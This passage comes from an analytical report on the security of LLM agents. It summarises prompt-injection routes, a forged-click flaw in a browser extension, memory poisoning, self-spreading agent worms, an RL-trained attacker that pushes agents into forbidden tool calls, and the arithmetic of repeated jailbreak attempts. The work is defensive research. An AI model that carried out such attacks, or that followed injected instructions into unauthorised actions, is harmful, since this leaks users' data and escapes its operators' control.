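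| Entry point | Example | Inherited, new, or old by a new route |
|---|---|---|
| User | An employee types a jailbreak | Inherited |
| Web page | The printer's site contains hidden instructions | Old weakness, new route |
| Tool result | A file search returns a contract in which a supplier has planted instructions | Old weakness, new route |
| Tool description | An outside company's tool arrives with instructions in its description | Old weakness, new route |
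| Memory | The assistant saves an instruction from one job and follows it in a later one | Old weakness, new route, with a new delay |
| Other agents | A purchasing agent passes on text that has already fooled it | Old weakness, new route, with borrowed trust |

The employee's jailbreak exploits the same weakness as in chat, though the result may now be an email instead of a paragraph. Most of the other entries exploit the model's difficulty in separating information from instructions. A chatbot has that difficulty too, such as when a user pastes in a stranger's email, but an agent fetches hostile text on its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails.

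Hostile content can do harm without containing instructions. Kim and colleagues list false data as a separate kind of attack, such as attacker-supplied values for a payment. If someone changed the bank account number on the printer's website, a model that ignored every hidden instruction might still pass the false number to the accounts department. An employee who read the page could make the same mistake. A payment tool adds a new risk, because the agent could send the money before anyone had checked the number.

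Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for attack. The scaffold shows them to the model at the start of every job, so a hostile description can influence work that has nothing to do with that tool. The *Systematic Survey* gives the example of a malicious tool server that steals data through instructions hidden in its descriptions. A tool's supplier could also hide harmful code in the tool itself, which would do damage when the tool runs even if the model followed no hostile instruction.

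When an agent has lasting memory, an attack can take effect later. CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent's memory* describes research from July 2026 in which one email led an agent to store a false fact and hide the change. Messages from other agents create a different problem, because the receiving agent may have good reason to trust an agent that an attacker has already manipulated.

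However, the third premise, that every component adds a weakness, is too broad. A calculator that accepts and returns only numbers gives an attacker hardly any room for hostile text and no useful power. The office assistant's three tools also pose very different risks. The web tool brings in text that anyone can write, the file search brings in text mostly from the firm and its suppliers, and the email tool brings in little text but can do the most damage.

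### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

Some attacks on agents involve no hostile text. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. The extension had nine built-in tasks that a click on Claude's website could start. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension did not check whether a person or a script made the click, so another extension with access to the site could start a task with a forged click.

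In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" it ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. Seven weeks after Manifold reported the flaw, The Hacker News unpacked the version Anthropic was then distributing and confirmed that the flaw was still there.

The attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen, because the flaw was in the extension. Manifold classed it as indirect prompt injection because the forged click triggers a prompt. Under the narrower definition used here, it is not a prompt injection, because Anthropic wrote the prompt, and it is not a jailbreak, because reading a user's email at the user's request breaks no safety rule. Better refusal training would not have helped, because the request was permitted even though an attacker had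 triggered it.

In April, LayerX found an earlier flaw, which it called ClaudeBleed, that let another extension send Claude any prompt. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such callers to the nine tasks. This partial restriction was an improvement because an attacker could no longer write the instructions. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the change did not limit who could request those tasks.

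Other products had similar problems. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in September that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, in some cases gaining access to files and sensors.

Connecting two components can also create a danger that neither poses alone. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described such a case in November 2026. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. An extension that controlled Claude's website could use this link to run code outside the browser, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman warns that other Claude features connect the web to a desktop agent in the same way.

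These cases are the clearest support for the third premise. Chatbots also run on ordinary software that has flaws, but an attacker would gain very little from a forged click on a chatbot with no access to the user's accounts.

### Eight agent designs with one model

Individual attacks can't show how much an agent's design matters in general, so researchers need to keep the model the same and change what surrounds it. *AGENT-FENCE* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent designs, all running the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each of 91 research questions, every agent made a plan, found sources, answered and then took follow-up questions.

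The researchers introduced 14 kinds of attack gradually during these conversations. They counted a security break if the record of a run showed, for example, that the agent had made a forbidden tool call, obeyed a source without authority, or saved a hostile instruction in memory. A wrong answer counted only if hostile content had caused it. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each design's break rate.

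| Agent design | Average break rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 51% ± 7 |
| CrewAI | 48% ± 6 |
| BabyAGI | 45% ± 8 |
| OpenDevin | 42% ± 5 |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% ± 6 |
| Open-Researcher | 36% ± 7 |
| LlamaIndex | 34% ± 5 |
| LangGraph | 29% ± 4 |

AutoGPT's rate was 76% higher than LangGraph's, although the same model made the decisions in both. Designs with broader tools, more retries or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools did worse. Most designs next to each other in the table differ by less than the spread within each one, so the gap between top and bottom is more reliable than the exact order. Puppala and colleagues standardised the prompts and tools where they could, and don't present the table as a ranking of the real products.

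Their tests of single components bear more directly on the inheritance argument. In two of the designs, switching off lasting memory cut breaks by up to 35% for attacks through poisoned search material and attacks on the agent's plan. Switching off automatic retries greatly reduced the success of attacks that run up the user's bill. With looser settings, breaks rose from 22% to 49% for misuse of code execution and from 18% to 46% for attacks on work that one agent delegates to another. So particular components did add weaknesses, and developers could reduce some of them by changing a setting.

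Some of the paper's figures contradict each other, though. A grid of attacks and designs shows direct prompt injection succeeding at least 30% of the time against all eight designs, but the text gives an average success rate below 20%. The stated average for attacks that confuse an agent about who has authority is 54%, but the grid shows only one design where they succeed at least 30% of the time. Even if those attacks always worked on that design and worked almost 30% of the time on the other seven, the average would be only about 39%. These contradictions cast doubt on the paper's ranking of attacks, in which hostile prompts matter much less than attacks on budgets and authority.

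AgentFence also doesn't compare the agents with a chatbot, and its tasks are harmless research questions. It is fairly good evidence that design changes how often an agent fails under attack, but it can't show whether agents fail more often than chatbots or whether any of the designs makes a model easier to jailbreak.

### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Developers can connect a model to its tools through function calling or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024. In function calling, a single program written by the developer describes the tools to the model and runs the model's calls. MCP divides this work between a client, which contains the agent, and a separate server, which runs the tools and sends back the results.

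Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, compared the two arrangements in 3,250 attack scenarios, using seven models and tools for finance and health care. They kept the default settings and added no extra security. They describe one pass through an agent as:

R = ρ(r(S, U, T), O), where O = Fₙ(Fₚ)

The model's reasoning step r uses the system prompt S, the user's prompt U and the list of tools T to select a tool Fₙ and its parameters Fₚ. Running the tool produces the output O, and a final step ρ uses all of these to produce the response R. An attacker can try to tamper with any of these seven items.

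Some of the attacks target the model by putting hostile text in the prompts or in a tool's output. Others target the software, for example by adding a false tool to the list or changing the parameters of a call. In the office assistant, a software attack might replace the recipient's address after the model has filled in the right one.

Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.6% with MCP. With MCP, attacks on the software succeeded 57% of the time and attacks on the model 68.3%. Gasmi and colleagues attribute the lower rate to MCP's separate server, which an attacker would have to break into instead of altering a single request. They attribute the higher rate to the larger amount of text that MCP passes between programs and keeps during a session, which creates more chances for hostile instructions to reach the model.

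MCP's overall rate is about halfway between its two separate rates, so the two kinds of attack probably had roughly equal weight. If they did, function calling must have failed against more than 78% of the software attacks. Which of the two does better overall therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and a test set of only attacks on the model would have favoured function calling.

The success rates are hard to apply to real agents. Some of the software attacks assume that the attacker can already intercept messages between the agent and its tools, which is a large advantage. The results also varied with the company hosting the model. Hostile text in the system prompt worked with function calling on Microsoft's Azure but not on Amazon's AWS, so not every difference comes from the architecture. Even so, the comparison suggests that changing an agent's structure can remove weaknesses as well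 as add them, since the separate server seems to have closed some routes of attack while opening others.

### Can a safeguard detect an attack somewhere else?

The *Systematic Survey* argues that no single safeguard can cover a whole agent, which would make extra components matter more. Its Layered Attack Surface Model divides an agent into seven layers: the foundation model, reasoning and planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. The survey states a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack confined to another.

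The reasoning behind such a result is simple. Suppose that a control at layer i can observe only layer i, and that an attack changes only layer j. Everything the control observes is then the same with or without the attack, so:

Pr(alarm at i | attack at j) = Pr(alarm at i | no attack)

The control may still raise false alarms, but it will raise them equally often with or without an attack, so it is useless as a detector.

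Most of this follows from how the survey defines its layers, which have separate trust boundaries and separate points where a defence can act. If an attack stays within one layer and a control observes only another, the control is useless against that attack by definition. The theorem assumes that real attacks stay within one layer, and that assumption needs evidence.

Many attacks do not stay in one layer. Hidden text on the printer's website enters through a tool, changes the model's plan and ends in a tool call that sends an email. A check on outgoing email could catch this attack even though the weakness is in the model. The *Systematic Survey* itself stresses that information moves between layers in ways that are hard to inspect. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, attribute agents' insecurity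 to weak isolation, which lets a weakness in one layer spread to the next. An attack that spreads this way may leave traces in several layers, and the theorem does not apply to it.

The forged click in Claude for Chrome comes closer to what the theorem describes. The attack took place in the extension's code and the model received a normal prompt, so no training could have taught the model to notice it. The approval box could still stop the attack without detecting it, if the user declined. Limits on what an agent may do also work without detection, because they reduce the harm whatever the cause. The theorem concerns only detection, so it doesn't show that such limits are useless.

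The theorem does give a good reason to test more than the model. A company that checks only whether its model refuses harmful requests will miss a forged click or a dishonest tool supplier. Research has been similarly narrow. Of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 66% dealt with attacks on an agent's inputs, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, and only 4.7% dealt with its actions, such as misuse of tools.

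### Designs that close routes

A more basic objection to the inheritance argument is that an agent can be safer than a chatbot. A general chatbot accepts any request from its user and can write about any subject, while a specialised agent may do neither. Suppose the firm replaces its office assistant with a program in which employees pick a supplier from a list and get back one price and one date. The model inside may be as easy to jailbreak as before, but employees have nowhere to type a jailbreak, and a threatening letter would not fit in either field. An attacker could still reach the model through the supplier's website, but could at most falsify the price or the date.

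Kim and colleagues describe seven design choices that affect an agent's exposure. Each runs from very little freedom to a great deal.

| Design choice | Least freedom | Most freedom | What more freedom adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | None | Any source | Poisoned data and injected instructions |
| Sensitive data | None | Any the agent can find | Larger leaks |
| Workflow | Simple chat | The model decides each step | Attackers can redirect the work |
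| Actions | Text only | Changing files, running commands | More serious damage |
| Memory | None | Lasting, across sessions | Poisoned memories and private data to steal |
| Tools | None | Any tool, including unknown ones | More ways in |
| User interface | Text only | Interactive web elements | More ways in |

The office assistant has a lot of freedom in its outside information, workflow and actions, but little in its memory and tools. The firm could make it safer one row at a time, for instance by limiting the web tool to a list of suppliers' sites. But each restriction also makes the assistant less useful. If it can read only listed sites, it can't check a new supplier's prices.

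A simple chatbot has the least freedom in every row, so this scheme can never rate an agent as safer than a chatbot. The scheme measures how attackers can get in and how much they can reach, but not the harm from text that a user persuades a chatbot to write. For a firm that worries mainly about employees misusing a model, the price-and-date program is safer than a general chatbot, even though only the program reads websites.

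Web browsers provide some evidence that isolation matters in practice. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading a user's data on another. An AI agent that can read every open page may carry data from one site to another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warned in January that agents were bringing back attacks that browser defenses had stopped, and recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents.

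In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers and found wide differences in how their agents could interact with web pages. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to steal content from other sites. The University of Washington, where both work, reports that four of the seven browsers created ways around the same-origin policy and that a demonstration attack succeeded on one. All seven had an agent, so the danger seems to have depended on how much each agent could reach. Prompt injection exploits an old weakness of the model, but good isolation can stop it from exposing a user's bank account.

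Isolation and narrow workflows protect an agent only if the software enforces them properly. Claude for Chrome had a narrow workflow of nine listed tasks, but an attacker could still misuse it because the extension never checked who was making the request. A narrow design also does little against an attack that stays within the permitted tasks. If the office assistant's job is to email price summaries to accounts, it can send a false price without breaking any restriction.

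The inheritance argument therefore holds in a weaker form. An agent keeps its model's weaknesses wherever attackers can reach the model and the model's decisions can do harm. A new component adds risk when it brings in text that outsiders can write, gives the agent more power, or contains faulty code, and many popular components do at least one of these. A component can also reduce risk by narrowing what people can ask for or what the agent can do. The number of components is a poor guide to risk, because an agent with one tool that runs any command it finds on the web could easily be more dangerous than one with ten tools that each do one small job.

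## What it means for risk to compound

Writers on agent security often warn that an agent's risks compound. Kim and colleagues argue that an early failure spreads through an agent's components and grows into a threat to the whole system. Their example is EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email led an agent to send private data to an attacker's server without the user doing anything. The case shows that several weaknesses can combine in one attack, but not how much more likely or damaging the combination is than its parts.

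The word "compound" runs together at least four claims, each with its own arithmetic.

| Claim | What it says | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| More entry points | Hostile text can arrive in more places | The chance that at least one route works |
| More attempts | An attacker can keep trying | The chance that at least one try works |
| Spread | One compromised component compromises the next | The chance of passing each link, and the number of links |
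| Greater harm per success | A successful attack does more damage | Probability times severity |

### More entry points

Suppose that attackers target several entry points during one task, and that the attack on entry point i succeeds with probability pᵢ. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Each 1 − pᵢ is the chance that one attack fails, and ∏ means multiplying these together to get the chance that they all fail.

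Imagine that the firm gives its office assistant a tool from an outside company. The assistant then has four entry points under attack: the employee's messages, web pages, files and the new tool's description. With invented success rates of 2%, 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 4.4% per task

If the attacks aren't independent, the total can be lower or very slightly higher. It is 2% if the weaker attacks succeed only on tasks where the strongest one also succeeds. If no two attacks succeed on the same task, it is the sum of the four rates, 4.5%. The total can't exceed that sum, so extra entry points can at most add their risks together, not multiply them.

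Some overlap is likely, because the same model processes all four kinds of text and may be vulnerable to attacks in all of them on the same task. The 4.4% also assumes that somebody attacks every entry point every time. An attacker who could choose only one route would take the best one and succeed 2% of the time. New entry points may matter most because they give new attackers a way in. For example, a stranger who can't type messages as an employee can still put text on a website.

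The calculation takes the four rates as fixed. If adding a memory made the assistant more likely to obey web pages, the 1% for web pages would be too low, and so would a sum based on it. Rates measured on separate parts can therefore understate the risk of the complete agent.

### More attempts

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

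P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per attempt, this gives 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. But published success rates are averages over many requests, and the formula overstates the risk if the successes cluster on a few of them. Suppose that an attack always works on five requests out of a hundred and never on the other 95. Its average success rate is 5%, and after a thousand attempts at each request it will still have worked on only those five.

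Real results lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security company Gray Swan's tests of an older Anthropic model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) tests attacks by one agent on another. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to each single-attempt rate.

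| Test | One attempt | More attempts | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Nellessen and Kachman) | 56.0% | 10 | 76.6% | over 99.9% |

The Claude rows are for prompt injections, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks. Still, in all three tests, repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but much less than the formula predicts. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 3% to 11% over ten runs, which is also below the 26% expected if the runs were independent. The setting matters too, since prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

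To predict the effect of many attempts, researchers need to know how the success rate varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success probability θ and average over the requests:

ASR(N) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᴺ]

Here E is the average over all requests. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters α and β. For large N, this leads to:

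ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many requests are very hard to break, so extra attempts help less. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average success rate is 9% per attempt. The model gives a success rate of about 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. With the same average rate, the simple formula would give 99.99% after only 100 attempts.

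Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of under two percentage points. They also found that the attack most likely to succeed on a single attempt may not be the most successful over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt had a lower success rate at first than a more sophisticated attack, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

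Other researchers dispute the exact shape of the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely did, and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution can't describe that pattern, so the paper adds a group of requests whose success rate is zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also rejects a clean power law and models the variation with a different distribution. The choice of model matters for predictions far beyond the data. If some requests never succeed, the attacker's overall success rate stays below 100%, whereas Feng and colleagues' curve eventually approaches 100%. But all three models allow for requests differing in difficulty, and that variation is enough to rule out raising an average to the power of n.

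The formula underestimates the risk when an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with an automated attacker that reworded or split up requests after a refusal. These adaptive messages raised the success rate by 20.1 percentage points on average, to 90.6%.

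Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), simply asking the same harmful questions several times appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a judge model assessed the answers and 42% in an informal reading by hand. Part of a measured increase in success with more attempts can therefore come from false positives.

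### Attacks that must pass every stage

For a user who tries four entry points, one success is enough. Other attacks must get through a series of stages, and then the chance of success is a product:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Each q is the chance of passing one stage after passing all the earlier ones. No q can be more than 1, so adding a stage can only lower the chance of passing every stage or leave it unchanged.

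Suppose the office assistant fetches the printer's web page on 80% of tasks and follows hidden text there 10% of the time. An instruction hidden on the page then succeeds on 8% of tasks. Now the firm splits the job between two agents, one that reads web pages and one that sends email. When the first agent follows the hidden text, the text must also get into that agent's notes, and the second agent must follow it too. If both happen in a quarter of those cases, the attack succeeds on 2% of tasks. Adding the second agent cuts this risk by three quarters, though that agent may have entry points of its own.

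*CompoSkill* (2026) measured this kind of loss in chains of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill passed a security scanner on its own, but a chain of them could, for example, read private data and send it out. In attacks that did not name the skills, agents assembled the risky chain in up to 80.6% of runs and still produced the harmful effect in up to 71.1%. When the attacker knew the system's internals, the highest figures were 83.3% and 59.7%. These maximums may come from different test conditions, but the paper reports that agents consistently formed chains more often than they completed them.

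*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) proposes a simpler method, scoring a chain by its hardest stage. For one fixed chain, this score is an upper bound on the chance of success, because no attack can pass all the stages more often than it passes the hardest one. But the paper calls the score a lower bound on the total risk, because attackers may find other chains.

Tools can also make an attack designed for conversation less effective. In *AJAR* (2026), a jailbreak that gradually steers the conversation succeeded 91.0% of the time against a text-only model and 78.0% of the time when the model had tools. The success rate of a jailbreak that relies more on setting up roles at the start rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. *AJAR* suggests that tool calls and their results interrupt the story that gradual steering depends on, but can make a role-play seem more concrete. It did not test this explanation separately,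 but the results show that adding a component can lower one jailbreak's success rate while raising another's.

### Unsafe plans and safe answers

An attack can get through the early stages of an agent and fail at the last one. Mia and colleagues looked for this pattern by attacking different components of one agent, using harmful requests from AgentHarm's chat version. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the agent's final answers, and GPT-5-mini judged the results.

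The researchers used three attacks. TRACE targets planning by breaking a harmful task into steps and revising them in response to feedback. MINJA uses ordinary-looking queries to plant hostile content in the agent's memory. AgenticRed automatically evolves better jailbreak prompts. They also tested each attack against a self-evaluation defence, in which a model checks the answer for harm before releasing it.

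| Attack | Harmful final answers (ASR) | Unsafe component | ASR with self-evaluation | Unsafe component with self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 26.0% of plans | not reported | not reported |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% of plans | 0% | 93.6% of plans |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 93.2% of memory | 0% | 95.7% of memory |
| AgenticRed | 25.0% | 35.1% of plans | 0% | 26.1% of plans |

TRACE made nearly all the plans unsafe without producing more harmful answers. Self-evaluation then removed every harmful answer but left the plans unchanged. Mia and colleagues conclude that the final attack success rate can hide serious compromise inside an agent, and their figures strongly support this for planning.

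The smaller differences are less reliable. The ASRs are all consistent with a test set of 52 requests. If so, TRACE's apparent improvement over no attack is one request, MINJA's increase is two and AgenticRed's is six. Zero successes in 52 would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. AgenticRed may have no effect on planning. The two rates for unsafe plans, 26.0% and 35.1%, match 13 out of 50 and 13 out of 37, so the number of unsafe plans may have stayed the same while fewer plans were scored.

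The meaning of "unsafe" matters even more. The judge checked final answers for meaningful help with the harmful request, but Mia and colleagues give no similar criteria for plans. With no attack, the judge rated 75% of the agent's task-related tool interactions and 94% of its search queries as unsafe, although only 13.5% of final answers were harmful. The judge probably marked any step that served a harmful request as unsafe, even a search that would do no damage by itself.

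An unsafe plan does no harm if the software discards it. It becomes harmful if the user can read it and it contains dangerous instructions, if the agent acts on it before a check stops it, or if the agent saves it and follows it later. Having the agent evaluate its own final answer does not prevent any of these.

In these experiments, however, the damage did not clearly spread from planning to tools. Under TRACE, 68% of tool interactions were unsafe, compared with 75% without an attack. A different small model, Qwen3.5-4B, handled tools by default, so the contrast between tool use and final answers may be partly due to the different models.

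The memory result has a similar limit. MINJA is designed to put hostile content in memory, and the agent retrieved that content every time, so a figure above 91% mainly confirms that the attack planted it. There is no rate of unsafe memory without the attack for comparison. Poisoned memory led to harmful answers much less reliably. Mia and colleagues also ran the three attacks separately, so their experiments can't show whether poisoning an agent's memory makes an attack on its planning more effective.

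### Spread between agents

A compromised agent can attack others, so the number of agents matters as well as the chance of success. Suppose each compromised agent contacts k others and each contact succeeds with probability q. On average, it compromises k × q new agents. The attack tends to die out if that number is below 1, and can grow until it runs out of new targets if it is above 1. At a 20% success rate, an agent that contacts three others compromises an average of 0.6 agents, while one that contacts ten compromises an average of two.

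In a single line of agents, by contrast, the attack is less likely to reach each successive agent. If each agent passes it on half the time, it gets through five handovers only about 3% of the time. So whether more agents make an attack worse depends on how they are connected and how easily each one is compromised.

Researchers have built several agent worms, attacks that copy themselves from one agent to the next. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an early worm, Morris II, showed that a self-copying prompt could spread between AI applications, and a later one, Prompt Infection, spread through messages between agents. The paper's own worm moves between different agent products through files the agents keep, without any human action. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which an infected agent stores the hostile instruction where it will load again in every session,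 then passes it to other agents in shared channels. In these attacks memory and communication do work together, because the infection persists in memory and spreads through communication.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading with teams of language models and found that ten of them pass free text between roles, which a worm could use to spread. The paper argues that defences lower the worm's success rate at each handover but don't bring it to zero. By the arithmetic above, they may not need to, because halving q or limiting how many others each agent can contact can be enough to make an outbreak die out.

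The same paper describes how false information can spread between agents without any hostile instructions. One agent accepts a false claim as true and passes it on, and the others repeat it. A purchasing agent might take a false price from a forged invoice and give it to the office assistant, which would email it to accounts. A defence that looks for compromised agents would find nothing wrong with either one.

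Nellessen and Kachman measured a single handover in detail. A small attacker model with no tools talked to a larger agent that controlled simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts. The attacker tried to get the agent to do things the agent would normally refuse, such as revealing a customer's personal details. An attack counted as successful if the agent made the forbidden tool calls, so the main result did not depend on a judge's opinion.

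The researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked. They then tested it on 41 new tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Against a Qwen2.5-32B agent, it succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the same model without this training. The agent's refusal rate fell from 66.8% to 10.0%.

The attacker learned to send short commands that resemble system instructions, rather than the elaborate persuasion the researchers had expected. During training, a version limited to one message peaked at 73.1%, almost as high as the 77.4% for a version that could hold a conversation.

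The attack's success rate varied widely across other models. It was 57.8% against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1.0% against Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% against GPT-5 Nano and 0% against Claude 3 Haiku. If all the agents in a team run the same vulnerable model, an attack could therefore compromise them all, while a team using different models might stop it at the first resistant agent.

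The rise from 1.7% to 67.0% measures how much training improved the attacker. It doesn't show that agents fool other agents more easily than people do, because no human attackers took part. The researchers also chose tasks on which the untrained attacker nearly always failed, so its success rate was low by design. The tool-using agent obeyed the attacker but did not go on to attack anyone else, so the experiment measured one step of spread and not how an attack would grow over many steps.

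### Greater harm per success

Even if agents were no easier to jailbreak than chatbots, a success could do more damage. The usual way to combine the two is expected harm, which is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by its severity:

Expected harm = P(success) × severity

Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter on 10% of attempts, and each letter causes one unit of harm. The attacker succeeds with an agent on only 2% of attempts, but the agent sends the letter to a hundred people, causing 100 units. The expected harm per attempt is 0.1 units for the chatbot and 2 for the agent, which is 20 times as much even though the attack succeeds one-fifth as often.

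Here, risks can literally multiply. A new tool that doubles an attack's chance of success and makes each success ten times as harmful raises expected harm twentyfold. A restriction, such as limiting the email tool to one recipient at a time, can lower expected harm by the same multiplication.

Kim and colleagues compare design choices and link severity mainly to sensitive data, actions and the user interface. For example, an interface that loads links automatically can leak data without a click. Their reasoning is sound, but they rank designs by danger without estimating how much more dangerous one is than another. The main benchmarks don't measure that difference either. On AgentHarm, completing an insulting message and completing an order for a forged passport can both score 100%.

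### Testing whether the whole exceeds the sum of its parts

Researchers have best measured the effect of repeated attempts, by comparing success rates on the same model at different numbers of tries. They have mostly tested entry points one route or one setting at a time. They have shown that attacks can spread between agents and have measured some of the links, but only in test systems, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Claims that each successful attack does more harm rest mainly on argument and on cases such as EchoLeak and the GTG-1002 campaign.

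None of this establishes the strongest version of the claim, that components are more dangerous together than their separate risks would suggest, but some attacks show that it can be true. *AGATE* (2026) describes compositional attacks, in which each operation, such as reading a file or forwarding a message, can be legitimate, but the combination crosses a boundary the agent should respect. Checking each step separately could therefore miss the attack.

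*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes closest to demonstrating this directly. It splits an attack into pieces placed in different parts of a multi-agent system, where the attacker has already compromised one agent. The attack almost never activated when only some of the pieces were present, but it succeeded much more often when all of them were present and the prompts had been optimised for the purpose. Adding up the near-zero risks of the separate pieces would have missed the danger. The attack was designed to work this way, however, so it shows that such combinations exist but doesn't show that they are common.

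*Runaway Reaction* (2026) gave five models the same sets of individually harmless skills that could together produce malicious behaviour. The models differed consistently in how often this happened. The paper attributes most of the variation to how well each model could connect the skills and keep track of intermediate results, but some runs also stopped because the model recognised the danger. As models improve, they could therefore become more exposed to such attacks because they are better at linking tools, or less exposed if they also get better at recognising where the steps lead.

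Combining jailbreak techniques can have a similar effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found that three techniques a model could defend against individually succeeded in five of seven categories of harm when combined. Seven categories is a very small sample, and the result concerns combining techniques in a prompt rather than adding components to an agent.

A convincing experiment would test four versions of one agent with the same model, tasks and attacks. One version would have neither of two components, such as web access and lasting memory, two would have one component each, and one would have both. If P₀, P_web, P_mem and P_both are their attack success rates, the excess due to the combination is:

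I = P_both − P_web − P_mem + P₀

Suppose the failure rate is 2% with neither component, 5% with only web access and 3% with only memory. Web access adds three points and memory adds one, so if the effects simply add, the agent with both will fail 6% of the time and I will be zero. If it fails 15% of the time instead, I is nine points, and the combination is much more dangerous than the separate effects predict. A negative I would mean that the components' weaknesses overlap or that one component hinders attacks on the other.

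The experiment would have to give the attacker the same total number of attempts against every version. Otherwise the agent with more entry points would also face more attacks, and the experiment would mix up two kinds of compounding. The researchers should record severity separately, since a component could leave the success rate unchanged and still make each successful attack more harmful.

*CoSA* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares the same agent before and after adding skills, on 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and business, and starts every run from an identical copy of the workspace. It compares overall success rates, but notes that a stricter test would also need, for each task, a run in which the original agent behaved properly and a record showing that the harmful run combined several skills, including a new one. Without that record, we can't rule out that the added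 skill is dangerous by itself.

Such an experiment also needs many more runs than the component tests by Mia and colleagues. At the rates in the example, 52 runs of each version would give I a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too wide to detect an excess of nine points. Running each version 500 times would reduce the margin to about four points.

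## What guardrails and permissions add

An attack that has to pass several stages succeeds less often than one that has to pass a single stage, and defenders can exploit this by adding stages of their own. Defence in depth means using several different safeguards, so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. If safeguard i misses a share fᵢ of attacks, and the safeguards fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all m of them is:

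P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Suppose the office assistant's model complies with 10% of jailbreaks, and the firm adds a filter that misses 10% of jailbreaks. If the two fail independently, 1% of jailbreaks get past both. A third independent safeguard that also misses 10% would cut that to 0.1%.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model and the filter fail independently. The filter misses 10% of all jailbreaks on average, but the firm needs to know what share it misses of those that have already fooled the model. If the same cover stories fool both, the filter adds nothing and the pair still lets 10% through. Safeguards are likely to miss the same attacks when they use the same model, learn from the same examples of attacks or judge the same text.

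Sometimes one safeguard fails while another still works. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's full production safeguards held even for an early version of the model whose own refusals were weak.

### Fewer bad decisions or less damage

Some safeguards make it less likely that an agent will take a harmful step, while others limit the damage if it does.

| Safeguard | Example in the office assistant | Main aim |
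|---|---|---|
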